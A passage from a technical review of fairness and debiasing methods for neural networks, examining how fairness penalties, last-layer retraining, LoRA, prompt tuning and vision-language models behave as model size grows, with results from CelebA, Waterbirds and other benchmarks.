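where $\pi$ is women's share of the data. This is lowest at $p = \pi/\lambda$ if $\lambda$ is larger than $\pi$, and otherwise at $p = 1$. The same calculation applies to men without the label, using men's share. With shares of 58% and 42%, a network flexible enough to set each training prediction separately would therefore do best to fit every label exactly if $\lambda$ were below 0.42.

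A heavy penalty can instead make a model much less accurate. Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar (2026), in *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning*, trained five image networks of different designs to detect smiling in CelebA. When they made the penalty heavy enough to keep the gap in average raw scores below 0.001, accuracy fell to about 50% in all five networks, which is what chance would give if half the people were smiling.

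The strict limit didn't require this. Troxell and colleagues' own method trains the network with a final layer that changes each batch of scores as little as possible to meet the limit. With that layer, the same five designs reached between 81% and 92%. Equal average scores don't guarantee equal rates of positive decisions, so these networks may not satisfy demographic parity in the strict sense. Still, the comparison shows that a parity penalty can overwhelm the prediction loss even in modern networks.

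*You Only Debias Once* comes closest to testing the exception across model sizes. It trains two sets of weights, $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$, together. For each batch, it draws a random $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, uses $(1-\alpha)\omega_1 + \alpha\omega_2$ as the network's weights, and multiplies the parity penalty by $\alpha$. After training, the user chooses $\alpha$. The paper tests this method on CelebA with ResNets of 18, 34, 50 and 101 layers and two wider versions. All six networks offered a range of trade-offs between accuracy and parity, and the trade-off changed more smoothly in the larger networks than in the two smallest.

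This fits the exception, since the penalty evidently stayed effective as the networks grew, but it is weak support. The paper shows the comparison only in a chart, without figures for the accuracy lost at each size. It also doesn't establish that the networks fit all their training data. If some training errors remained, a penalty on errors might have worked just as well. The paper tests an equality-of-opportunity penalty on CelebA, but not across the six sizes. Training the same six networks with both penalties until they made no training errors would be a much better test.

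### Penalties that work only on the training data

A penalty that doesn't vanish can still overfit, closing the gap on the training examples but not on new ones. Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this even for demographic parity in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, the parity gap was larger on test data than on training data, particularly when there were few examples. Some penalties doubled this difference compared with ordinary training.

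Laakom and colleagues prove an upper limit on the difference. It grows with how strongly the trained weights depend on the particular training examples, and with

$$\frac{1}{n_0+2} + \frac{1}{n_1+2}$$

where $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the sizes of the two groups. For 1,000 people, this is about 0.004 if the groups are equal and 0.011 if they are split 900 to 100. For equalized odds, the limit depends on the smallest combination of group and label, which in the hair color task would be blond men.

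The theory suggested a simple remedy, drawing half of every training batch from each group. With 2,500 COMPAS examples, this reduced the test gap between the sexes from 2.6 points to 0.3 for one penalty and from 9.8 to 0.8 for another, but only from 13.6 to 12.6 for a third. The experiments didn't vary network size, so they don't show whether larger networks overfit a parity penalty more.

Cherepanova and colleagues studied overfitting in larger networks. For their first task, they fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained DenseNet121 to detect five conditions in chest X-rays. They measured AUC, the probability that the network gives a random patient with the condition a higher score than a random patient without it. The table shows the difference in AUC between men and women, averaged over the five conditions.

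| Training | Training gap | Validation gap (about 44,700 images) | Test gap (234 images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| Equal-loss penalty | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.028 |
| Equalized-odds penalty | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.087 |
| Disparate-impact penalty | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.076 |

The equalized-odds penalty nearly doubled the gap on the test set, but that set has only 234 images, about 105 of them showing women. If ten of those women had a particular condition, moving one of them from the highest score to the lowest would change the women's AUC by 0.1, which is more than any gap in the table. On the much larger validation set, there was hardly any bias before the penalty, and the penalty left it unchanged. These results are poor evidence that penalties make bias worse. They do support the premise of the vanishing argument, since the training gap was almost zero before anyone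 added a penalty.

The disparate-impact penalty compares the two groups' average outputs as a ratio, so it is a version of demographic parity. But its result doesn't test the exception, because the team measured AUC rather than parity.

Cherepanova and colleagues also applied the penalties to held-out images that the network wasn't learning to classify. All three test gaps were above the baseline, between 0.054 and 0.091. The authors suggest that the network overfit the penalty on the held-out images. But the AUC gap on those images also rose slightly, from 0.007 to between 0.008 and 0.010. This fits better with another of their explanations, that the penalties are poor substitutes for equal AUC.

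Their second task was face recognition on CelebA, where they trained on 9,177 people and tested on 1,000 others. Without a penalty, a ResNet-18 recognized 93.2% of the men's test images and 88.6% of the women's. An equal-loss penalty with a weight of 0.5 reduced training accuracy from above 94% for both sexes to about 80% and removed the training gap. On new people, the gap fell only from 4.6 points to 4.3, and in a much deeper ResNet-152 it fell from 4.2 to 3.9. The penalty clearly affected training in both networks, but very little of its effect carried over to new faces.

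With the penalty's weight doubled to 1, the ResNet-152's test gap fell by 0.8 points in total, and its accuracy fell by 1.6 points for men and 0.8 for women. The ResNet-18's gap fell by 0.6 points, and its accuracy fell by 2.3 points for men and 1.7 for women. The larger network did slightly better on all three figures, but two networks are too few to establish a trend. A cruder method, giving 30% of the men's training images another man's name, reduced the gap more than either penalty did. The ResNet-18's test gap fell to 3.0 points, and its accuracy for women rose by 0.8 points.

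### Harm to groups outside the penalty

Only the equal-loss penalty reduced the average test gap on the X-rays. It worked best for consolidation (fluid or other material filling the lung's air spaces), where the gap between the sexes fell from 0.088 to 0.016. But the differences between age groups widened. Cherepanova and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering and suggest that large networks are especially prone to it because their decision boundaries are very flexible. The age result comes from the same small test set, so it may be partly chance.

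Their face recognition results give somewhat firmer evidence, but for a different intervention, which required the network to separate women's faces by a wider margin than men's. Dark-skinned people appeared in 6.3% of the validation images that the network got wrong only after this change, compared with 3.8% of those it got right only after the change. On a second dataset labeled by race, its accuracy fell by 4.6 points for Asian faces and 2.6 for Indian faces. The study didn't test whether this kind of harm increases with network size.

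### When few people have group labels

A small network can also make a fairness penalty vanish if the penalty covers very few people. In *FRAPPÉ*, Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues (2024) trained a three-layer network with MinDiff on the Adult income data but kept the group labels for only 0.1% of the training examples. Adult has 48,842 records, so this was fewer than 50 people. The gap in false-positive rates between groups soon vanished among these people but kept growing on the test data. When every training example had a group label, the gap stayed low on both the training and test data.

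Early stopping helped less here than in Veldanda and colleagues' large networks. It kept the network from overfitting the penalty, but also from learning the main task properly. MinDiff then struggled to beat a method that simply gave a random share of people the favorable answer.

Ţifrea and colleagues' alternative is to train the predictor without a penalty, freeze it, and then train a small correction:

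$$f_{\text{fair}}(x) = f_{\text{base}}(x) + T(x)$$

The correction $T$ minimizes the fairness penalty plus a measure of how far the new outputs are from the old ones. It can be as simple as a linear regression, and unlike separate cut-offs for each group, it doesn't require knowing anyone's group when the model makes a decision. For linear and logistic regression, this two-step procedure provably has the same solution as adding the penalty to the original loss. In neural networks, the procedure matched ordinary MinDiff when everyone had a group label and did much better when only 0.1% did, even without early stopping.

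This approach could suit large models, because the number of parameters trained with the penalty no longer depends on the size of the predictor. Training was also faster, taking 11.7 minutes to trace the full trade-off on Adult, compared with 85.4 for ordinary MinDiff. But the authors didn't test it on networks of increasing size, and it doesn't solve the original problem by itself. If the frozen network has memorized its training data, its MinDiff penalty on that data is already zero, so the best correction is to change nothing. An engineer would have to train the correction on examples that the network hasn't seen.

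## Retraining only a small part of a pretrained network

A large network that often gets blond men's hair color wrong may still compute the features it needs to get it right. The last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, so a network can have a good hair-color feature and still give too much weight to features related to sex. If this is the usual problem, an engineer could freeze most of the network and retrain a small part of it. That would take little compute even for very large models, and networks with better features should end up fairer.

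Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021), in *Overparameterisation and Worst-Case Generalisation*, tested this idea on CelebA and Waterbirds. They trained large networks by ERM and found that the groups formed reasonably separate clusters in the features just before the last layer. They then tried two corrections. One retrained only the last layer after discarding examples from the larger groups, and the other left the network unchanged and chose a separate cut-off for each group. Both were competitive with methods that change the full training run. With these corrections, larger models could do better on the worst group, whereas Sagawa and colleagues' large reweighted networks had done worse.

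### Deep feature reweighting

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, developed the retraining idea into a method called deep feature reweighting. It has four steps:

1. Train the whole network by ERM on the ordinary, unbalanced training set. This step needs no group labels.
2. Discard the last layer, freeze the rest, and use it to extract features $\phi(x)$ from held-out images. ResNet-50 gives 2,048 features per image.
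3. Balance the held-out set by keeping every image from the smallest group and drawing the same number at random from each of the others.
4. Fit a logistic regression to the balanced features. Repeat this with ten random balanced samples and average the weights.

With labels $y_i$ of −1 or +1, the regression minimizes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\!\big(1+e^{-y_i(w^\top\phi(x_i)+b)}\big)+\lambda\sum_j |w_j|$$

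The second term, an L1 penalty, sets the weights of many features to exactly zero. Its strength $\lambda$ is the only setting to tune.

The table gives test accuracy for a pretrained ResNet-50. The averages weight each group by its share of the training data.

| | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA hair color, ERM | 46.9% | 95.3% |
| CelebA hair color, last layer refitted | 88.3% | 91.3% |
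| Waterbirds, ERM | 74.9% | 98.1% |
| Waterbirds, last layer refitted | 92.9% | 94.2% |

Refitting raised worst-group accuracy by 41 points on CelebA and 18 on Waterbirds, but lowered average accuracy by about 4 points on each. Group DRO did about as well on the worst group (88.9% on CelebA and 91.4% on Waterbirds), but it needs group labels for the whole training set.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested whether the networks had learned to recognize birds. A network trained on a version of Waterbirds had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on normal test images and 93.7% when the same birds appeared on a plain grey background. A network trained only on grey backgrounds reached 95.5% on the grey test images, so training with spurious backgrounds had done little damage to the bird features.

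An ERM network trained on CelebA with all blond men removed classified only 21.7% of the worst group correctly. Refitting its last layer on balanced data that included blond men raised this to 89.0%. The network had evidently already learned a hair-color feature that worked on blond men, even though its original training set had none.

In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) tested whether debiasing the whole network gives it better features. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with standard training (ERM) and 90.6% with group DRO, a debiasing method. After the team retrained only the last layer of each network, the ERM network reached 91.1% and the group DRO network 90.0%. On all six datasets, debiasing the whole network first improved accuracy after last-layer retraining by at most 1 or 2 points.

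When regularization and early stopping make reweighting work in a large network, they may do so mostly by improving its last layer. On CelebA, training without weight decay gave the lowest worst-group accuracy before the last layer was refitted, about 5 points below the best setting, but the highest afterwards. Early stopping also made little difference after refitting.

### Why the last layer doesn't memorize again

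The last layer has far fewer parameters than the whole network, but this doesn't fully explain why refitting it works. The smallest group in Waterbirds' validation set has 133 images, so a sample balanced across the four groups has 532. With 2,048 weights, the regression could normally fit all 532 images perfectly.

The L1 penalty discourages this. Without it, worst-group accuracy fell from 92.9% to 87.7% on Waterbirds and from 88.3% to 86.0% on CelebA. But most of the improvement over ERM remained, so the balanced data must matter more than the penalty. As with subsampling, a classifier that relied on the background would have to memorize half the images.

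It also helps to refit the last layer on images that the network hasn't trained on. A network that has memorized a photograph of a blond man may give it features that a new photograph of a blond man wouldn't have. When Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last layer on balanced training images, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 80.7%. It was 89.0% when they kept blond men out of the first stage of training and used them only for refitting. Both versions drew their balanced samples from the training set, so the difference probably comes from what the network had memorized.

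Retraining more layers on the balanced held-out data made the results worse. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 88.3% for the last layer alone (deep feature reweighting), 83.0% for the last block of layers and 77.8% for the whole network. The retrained layers started from random weights, however, and a few hundred images can't train a whole network from scratch. In a fairer comparison, fine-tuning an entire ImageNet-pretrained network on the balanced data reached 84.4%, still about 4 points below deep feature reweighting.

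### How many group labels it takes

A balanced sample contains 532 images for Waterbirds and 728 for CelebA, but finding those images can require labeling many more. CelebA's validation set has 182 blond men among 19,867 images. If hair color is labeled, an engineer could find all 182 by checking the sex of the 3,056 blond people, then add a few hundred other images. Without hair labels, someone would have to look through nearly 20,000 photographs.

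More labeled data can still help. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) presents a method that corrects a trained model with a separate calibration set, and reports better results when that set is larger and more diverse.

LaBonte and colleagues compared ways of balancing the classes and chose between them by accuracy on the worst class, which requires no group labels. On Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, a dataset of toxic and non-toxic online comments, they picked the same method as they would have by using worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, that method reached a worst-group accuracy of 74.1% with a fully fine-tuned ConvNeXt-V2 of 88 million parameters, while deep feature reweighting reached 88.3% with the much smaller ResNet-50. The training set-ups differed, but a gap of 14 points suggests that a few hundred group labels can help more than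 a larger network.

### Larger and better-pretrained networks

Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 models on each of CelebA and Waterbirds, with different designs and kinds of pretraining. Models with higher average accuracy before refitting had higher worst-group accuracy afterwards, and the relationship was nearly linear.

The next table gives worst-group accuracy after refitting, combining their results for large ConvNeXt networks with Kirichenko and colleagues' results for ResNet-50. The ConvNeXt networks were pretrained on ImageNet-22k, which covers many more categories than the standard ImageNet used for ResNet-50.

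| | ResNet-50 | Large ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, features not fine-tuned | 73.1% | 88.3% |
| CelebA, features fine-tuned | 88.3% | 92.2% |
| Waterbirds, features not fine-tuned | 88.7% | 94.0% |
| Waterbirds, features fine-tuned | 92.9% | 97.2% |

The large networks did better in every row, and their advantage on CelebA was greatest without fine-tuning. A ConvNeXt that had never trained on CelebA matched a ResNet-50 that had been trained on it. The Waterbirds result is less impressive because ImageNet-22k has categories for many of the same bird species, as Izmailov and colleagues point out.

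Better networks weren't always less biased before refitting. On CelebA, the most accurate models started with worst-group accuracies of only 40% to 50%, about the same as ResNet-50, so refitting improved them at least as much. On Waterbirds, a large ConvNeXt started at 88.9% and gained about 8 points, compared with 18 for ResNet-50. Better networks were more accurate after refitting on both datasets, but refitting didn't consistently remove more bias from them.

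These comparisons can't isolate the effect of parameter count, because ConvNeXt also has a newer design and more pretraining data. LaBonte and colleagues' ResNet experiments are better controlled, because all five networks, with 11 million to 58 million parameters, were pretrained on standard ImageNet. The team found that size helped on Waterbirds but not on CelebA, and the Waterbirds benefit appeared whether they trained the whole network or only a linear probe.

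Their language experiments, which fine-tuned whole BERT models, also had mixed results. Increasing model size helped greatly on MultiNLI, where no model fitted all the training data. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy fell slightly once models were large enough to fit all the training data, even with suitable balancing. The team did not test whether freezing most of BERT would have prevented this decline.

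More recent tests add little evidence about the effect of model size. *Evidential Alignment* also improved worst-group accuracy on ViT-Base, with pretraining on either ImageNet-1K or the larger ImageNet-21K. This extends the evidence to a vision transformer, but both versions of the network are the same size, so the result doesn't show whether the method works better or worse as networks grow.

### Adding a fairness penalty to the last layer

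Retraining only a small part of a network may also keep fairness penalties from vanishing. In *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks*, Mao, Deng and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet-18 to predict hair color in CelebA. They compared training the whole network with a penalty for differences in error rates between men and women against training it by ERM and then retraining only the last layer with that penalty. The gap between men and women is the larger of the differences in their true-positive and false-positive rates.

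| Training | Training gap | Test gap | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, penalty | 0.0 points | 49.9 points | 91.4% |
| Last layer, no penalty | 30.8 points | 32.7 points | 91.3% |
| Last layer, balanced data | 10.0 points | 20.7 points | 90.8% |
| Last layer, penalty | 17.7 points | 15.3 points | 90.1% |
| Last layer, balanced data and penalty | 3.1 points | 10.7 points | 89.2% |

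The whole network fitted its training data perfectly, so its penalty fell to zero while the test gap stayed near 50 points. The last layer has only 512 features, too few to fit all 6,276 images in the balanced set, so the penalty continued to have an effect. Combining the penalty with balanced data cut the test gap by 39 points and lowered accuracy by about 2 points compared with the fully trained network.

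Some overfitting remained, as the test gap was still over three times the training gap. This may be because the balanced set included 1,387 blond men the network had already seen in training and only 182 new ones.

Another result from Mao and colleagues complicates the idea that bias lies mainly in the last layer. They fine-tuned one block of the network at a time on balanced data, and training any block except the input layer largely prevented the overfitting. The first block after the input usually worked best, although it has well over 100,000 parameters. Changing early features can evidently work as well as changing how the last layer combines them, and the balanced data may matter more than the choice of which part to train.

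The experiments used only ResNet-18, so they don't show whether the benefit grows with network size. But they suggest that a fairness penalty doesn't necessarily vanish when the frozen network is large, as long as the trainable part can't fit all the data.

### Training prompts for a frozen transformer

Visual prompt tuning also adapts a large model without changing its existing weights. The engineer gives the transformer a few trainable vectors, called prompts, alongside the vectors that represent an image's patches, and trains these prompts together with a new classifier. The prompts are numbers learned from data, unlike the written instructions that people give a chatbot.

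In *Fair-VPT*, Park and Byun found that ordinary prompt tuning left a large equalized-odds gap on CelebA's "attractive" task. Their method divides the prompts into "target" prompts, which should carry information about the label, and "cleaner" prompts, which should absorb information about sex. For each training image, the transformer's output has to predict attractiveness when all the prompts are visible and sex when the target prompts are hidden. Another term in the loss pushes these two outputs apart. Park and Byun then train a final classifier with the cleaner prompts hidden.

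All the methods in the table use the same frozen ViT-B/16, pretrained on ImageNet-21k. Balanced accuracy averages accuracy over the four combinations of sex and label, and the gap is the average of the differences in true-positive and false-positive rates.

| Method | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, no prompts | 78.4% | 68.7% | 41.6 points |
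| Ordinary prompt tuning | 81.7% | 75.0% | 32.1 points |
| Prompt tuning with FSCL+, an earlier fairness method | 69.3% | 66.5% | 20.6 points |
| Fair-VPT | 78.6% | 76.3% | 12.0 points |

Compared with ordinary prompt tuning, Fair-VPT narrowed the gap by 20 points and lowered accuracy by 3 points. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 66.7% for men labeled attractive and from 65.2% to 73.8% for women labeled unattractive. It fell for the other two groups, where ordinary prompt tuning had been about 90% accurate.

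Park and Byun attribute the bias mainly to the pretrained transformer. As evidence, they assigned each image to the class whose average features were closest, without training any prompts or classifier, and got a gap of 82.3 points. But in CelebA, the images labeled attractive are mostly of women, so the class averages reflect sex as well as attractiveness. A trained linear classifier on the same frozen features had a gap of 41.6 points, so a good part of the 82.3 points came from how the first method used the features.

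### Low-rank adaptation

For very large models, engineers often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a pretrained weight matrix $W$ and learns a small correction:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. With $d = k = 4{,}096$ and $r = 8$, the correction has 65,536 trainable numbers, while $W$ has almost 16.8 million. Unlike refitting the last layer, LoRA can change the features inside the network.

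LoRA might be expected to harm small groups because it limits what a network can learn. Pruning, which removes some of a network's weights, also does this, and it can lower accuracy on underrepresented groups even when overall accuracy stays high. In *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on models with 86 million to 7 billion parameters, using tasks that included classifying faces by age and sex and detecting hate speech.

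LoRA did not consistently make group differences larger or smaller. On ViT-Base, it lowered accuracy for Black people in age classification and widened the equalized-odds gap in sex classification. Both effects disappeared on Swin-v2-Large, a stronger vision transformer. Ding and colleagues suggest that the quality of the pretrained model matters. This is plausible, but the two networks differ in design as well as size. On hate speech about religious groups, whether LoRA or full fine-tuning produced larger group differences could depend on whether the model was Llama-2 7B or Mistral 7B.

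Changing LoRA's rank had little effect on fairness. LoRA could also match full fine-tuning on both training and test data, so having few trainable parameters didn't necessarily stop it from fitting the training set. Ding and colleagues tried to choose fine-tuning tasks that don't themselves train a model to be fair, so the study is evidence about LoRA's side effects, not about debiasing.

Fine-tuning with LoRA could make later debiasing harder because the resulting models' predicted probabilities tended to cluster near 0 and 1, and threshold adjustment works poorly when many people have almost the same score.

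### When the features aren't good enough

Refitting can't recover information that the network never learned. A ResNet-50 trained from scratch on Waterbirds' 4,795 images had a worst-group accuracy of 6.9%, and refitting raised it only to 53.9%. On CelebA, which has 162,770 training images, a network trained from scratch still reached 85.0% after refitting. Pretraining therefore matters most when the task's own dataset is small.

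A perfect spurious correlation can also prevent the network from learning the right feature. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks to identify a car or truck in images that had a handwritten 0 or 1 above the vehicle. When the digit always matched the vehicle in training, the refitted classifier was about as accurate as one that used features from a network trained only on the digits, whose accuracy was 61.4%. When the correlation was 99%, the refitted classifier identified the vehicle almost as well as if there had been no digits.

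Earlier layers may contain other useful information that is lost before the last layer. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) therefore selected features from every layer and retrained a classifier on them. This significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

Even when the last layer contains the right information, that information can be hard to separate from the spurious cue. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023) found that a linear classifier could predict both the label and the spurious feature well from pretrained features, but that removing the spurious feature was difficult even when its value was known for every image. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) transforms the features to be uncorrelated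 and have equal variance before fitting the classifier.

LaBonte and colleagues also found that, within each class, the minority group's features usually varied more along their main direction than the majority group's, even after fine-tuning with balanced classes. The class where this difference was larger usually also had the larger accuracy gap between groups. This suggests that correcting the last layer may not fix the whole problem, though it doesn't prove that the difference in variation causes the errors.

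Refitting only the last layer can leave much of a bias in place. In Kirichenko and colleagues' work on shape and texture, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified images by shape 21.4% of the time when an object's shape suggested one category and its texture another. Refitting its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%.

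## Fine-tuned vision models compared under equal tuning

Tan and colleagues designed their benchmark, NH-Fair, so that a carelessly tuned baseline wouldn't make debiasing look better than it is. They gave ordinary training (ERM) and 13 other methods the same tuning budget, trying 100 to 200 combinations of settings for each method on each dataset. With equal tuning, most of the 13 no longer clearly beat ERM. But all 13 started from the same pretrained ResNet-18, so the benchmark's evidence on model size comes only from models without debiasing.

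The seven datasets are CelebA, three other collections of photographs of people (UTKFace, FairFace and Facet), two collections of skin images (HAM10000 and Fitzpatrick17k), and Waterbirds. On CelebA, the task is to predict "wavy hair", a label applied to about 32% of the images.

### The no-harm criterion

A debiased model $h$ meets the benchmark's standard if its expected error is no higher than that of the ERM model in any group:

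$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(h(X),Y)\mid A=a\big] \le \mathbb{E}\big[R(h_{\text{ERM}}(X),Y)\mid A=a\big] \quad \text{for every group } a$$

This rules out closing a gap by making predictions worse for the better-off group.

The comparison depends on which ERM model serves as the baseline. Tan and colleagues take the best accuracy that any ERM model reached on each group, $a_0^\star$ and $a_1^\star$, and choose the model whose own accuracies $a_0$ and $a_1$ come closest to that ideal pair:

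$$\min \sqrt{(a_0^\star - a_0)^2 + (a_1^\star - a_1)^2}$$

They then choose one version of each debiasing method, excluding any that help only the better-off group. If any versions are more accurate than the baseline for both groups, they choose the one with the smallest accuracy gap. Otherwise, they choose the one with the smallest gap among versions that are more accurate for the worse-off group but less accurate for the other. If every remaining version is worse for both groups, they choose the one closest to the baseline.

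This procedure tends to favor light debiasing, because it picks a weak penalty that harms nobody over a strong one that removes a lot of bias. The results therefore don't show the most bias each method can remove.

### Results on CelebA

The table gives averages over five runs. The accuracy gap is the difference in overall accuracy between men and women, and the equalized-odds gap is the average of the differences in true-positive and false-positive rates.

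| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy gap | Equalized-odds gap | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RandAugment (randomly rotates, shifts or otherwise alters images) | 86.72% | 6.80 | 18.3 | 32.6 |
| Deep feature reweighting | 86.58% | 6.74 | 18.2 | 32.7 |
| **ERM, tuned** | 86.57% | 6.76 | 18.1 | 32.8 |
| LAFTR (trains features to hide sex) | 86.55% | 6.93 | 18.9 | 33.1 |
| OxonFair (adjusts thresholds) | 86.49% | 6.87 | 21.9 | 34.9 |
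| Resampling | 86.35% | 6.98 | 18.2 | 32.6 |
| Separate classifier for each sex | 86.35% | 6.93 | 19.4 | 33.3 |
| Group DRO | 86.12% | 6.31 | 21.3 | 33.6 |
| Bias mimicking (matches the mix of groups across classes) | 85.93% | 7.38 | 21.2 | 33.1 |
| GapReg (fairness penalty) | 85.62% | 5.90 | 6.1 | 24.1 |
| Mixup (blends images from different groups) | 85.61% | 6.90 | 12.9 | 29.2 |
| FSCL (draws together features of the same class) | 85.61% | 7.35 | 14.6 | 30.3 |
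| FIS (selects helpful training examples) | 83.05% | 8.94 | 24.2 | 33.2 |
| MCDP (parity-type penalty) | 80.26% | 7.52 | 10.4 | 6.9 |

Only RandAugment and deep feature reweighting were more accurate than the tuned baseline, by 0.15 and 0.01 points. The baseline's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.18 points across runs, so both gains could be noise. Four methods narrowed the equalized-odds gap, but all four lost accuracy. GapReg, Mixup and FSCL each lost about 1 point, and MCDP lost 6.

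GapReg was the only method that clearly narrowed all three gaps, though its equalized-odds result varied a lot between runs. It still failed the no-harm criterion. Tan and colleagues don't state which sex the models classified less accurately. However, 58.3% of the images show women, and that share and the baseline's overall accuracy imply that the baseline was about 84% accurate for women and 91% for men. By the same calculation, GapReg was 0.6 points less accurate than the baseline for women and 1.5 points less accurate for men.

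RandAugment, which needs no group labels, met the criterion on the test data of all seven datasets. Tan and colleagues recommend trying this kind of augmentation before specialized fairness methods. That is sensible advice for accuracy but weaker advice for debiasing, because RandAugment mostly made the classifier a little better for everyone, and it widened the accuracy gap between groups on five of the seven datasets. Deep feature reweighting met the criterion on every validation set but on only two of the seven test sets.

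Waterbirds was much easier to debias. Deep feature reweighting cut the equalized-odds gap there from 33.5 points to 2.2 and raised accuracy from 85.6% to 89.8%. Tan and colleagues conclude that spurious backgrounds may be easier to correct than differences between social groups, and they advise against relying on Waterbirds to judge fairness methods. This matters for the question of scale because several of the most encouraging results for large pretrained networks come from Waterbirds.

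### How a weak baseline changes the result

The optimizer, the rule for updating a model's parameters at each training step, affected ERM more than most other choices did. On CelebA, ERM reached 86.57% accuracy with an accuracy gap of 6.76 points when trained with SGD, and 86.11% with a gap of 7.89 points when trained with Adam. If the researchers had used Adam for the baseline, seven of the 13 methods would have appeared to improve both accuracy and the gap. Compared with the SGD baseline, only deep feature reweighting improves both, and only by hundredths of a point.

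Even NH-Fair's own baseline may be too weak on Waterbirds. The main comparison allowed only SGD and Adam, and ten methods were more accurate than the resulting ERM model, which scored 85.6%. In a separate test, ERM with the optimizer Adagrad reached 87.8%, a figure that only three of the methods beat. (Some of them might also have improved with Adagrad.)

Tan and colleagues compared how much the results varied with the optimizer, the batch size and the depth of the network. The optimizer had the largest effect in 23 of 35 combinations of dataset and measure. They recommend tuning the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, as carefully as the optimizer, although this comparison didn't isolate the learning rate's effect.

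Depth made almost no difference on CelebA. ERM networks with 18, 34, 50 and 101 layers all reached about 86.5% accuracy, with accuracy gaps of 6.8, 7.2, 7.2 and 7.0 points. On Waterbirds, going from 18 to 101 layers raised accuracy from 85.6% to 90.1% and cut the equalized-odds gap from 33.5 points to 19.4. Pham and colleagues had found the same contrast between the two datasets. But on Waterbirds, a ResNet-18 trained with half the batch size reached 88.1% accuracy and a gap of 24.3 points, so more than half of the apparent benefit of depth could come from tuning. A weak ERM model can exaggerate the effect of debiasing in the same way.

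Starting from ImageNet weights instead of training from scratch generally made ERM more accurate, especially on small datasets. It didn't harm the worse-off group, but it didn't consistently narrow the gaps either. Tan and colleagues didn't run the debiasing methods both with and without pretraining, so these results can't show whether pretraining changes the accuracy lost to debiasing.

### Larger vision-language models without debiasing

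Large vision-language models take an image and a written question and reply in text. Tan and colleagues asked twelve open models released in 2024 and 2025 whether the person in each CelebA test photograph had wavy hair. They did not train the models on this task or debias them. The column showing which sex the models classified less accurately is again calculated from the overall accuracy and the share of women.

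| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy gap | Less accurate for | Equalized-odds gap | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 50.2% | 5.9 | men | 11.2 | 22.4 |
| LLaVA-1.6 13B | 46.5% | 13.0 | men | 7.6 | 16.8 |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 44.8% | 20.8 | men | 2.6 | 8.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 65.0% | 2.8 | men | 4.7 | 18.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 42.6% | 25.3 | men | 4.7 | 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 68.8% | 4.7 | men | 7.3 | 8.3 |
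| Gemma 3 4B | 45.1% | 13.6 | men | 7.8 | 16.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.2% | 1.8 | men | 10.3 | 26.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74.0% | 4.5 | women | 7.2 | 25.5 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 82.0% | 9.6 | women | 13.4 | 23.7 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 76.2% | 17.9 | women | 5.4 | 11.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout 109B | 83.7% | 7.6 | women | 15.2 | 28.5 |

The accuracy gap more than tripled from the smallest LLaVA model to the largest, while the other two gaps shrank. In Qwen2.5-VL, the accuracy gap rose from 2.8 points to 25.3 and then fell to 4.7. Larger models don't reliably have smaller accuracy gaps, but these figures are poor evidence that larger models are more prejudiced.

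Much of the variation probably comes from how readily each model answers "yes". With one rewording of the question, Qwen2.5-VL 32B was 33.5% accurate and had parity and equalized-odds gaps of about 1 point. Always answering "yes" would give about 32% accuracy, so the model must have answered "yes" for nearly everyone. Its accuracy was 15% for men and 46% for women, which should be close to the share of each sex labeled wavy-haired. Answering "yes" for everyone treats the sexes identically but produces an accuracy gap of about 31 points, because fewer men have the label. Answering "no" for everyone produces the same gap in the other direction.

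LLaVA 34B leaned toward "yes". It was only 33% accurate for men, so it must have wrongly labeled at least half of them as having wavy hair. Llama 3.2 90B seems to have leaned toward "no", since it was 69% accurate for women and 87% accurate for men, barely above the 85% that always answering "no" would score for men. Changing the confidence threshold for a "yes" might remove much of these gaps.

Prompt wording can shift this tendency. Tan and colleagues tried two other wordings on one model from each family:

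| Model | Accuracy gap, original wording | First rewording | Second rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 13B | 13.0 | 12.0 | 8.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 25.3 | 31.3 | 32.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.8 | 3.9 | 23.6 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 9.6 | 10.2 | unusable answers |

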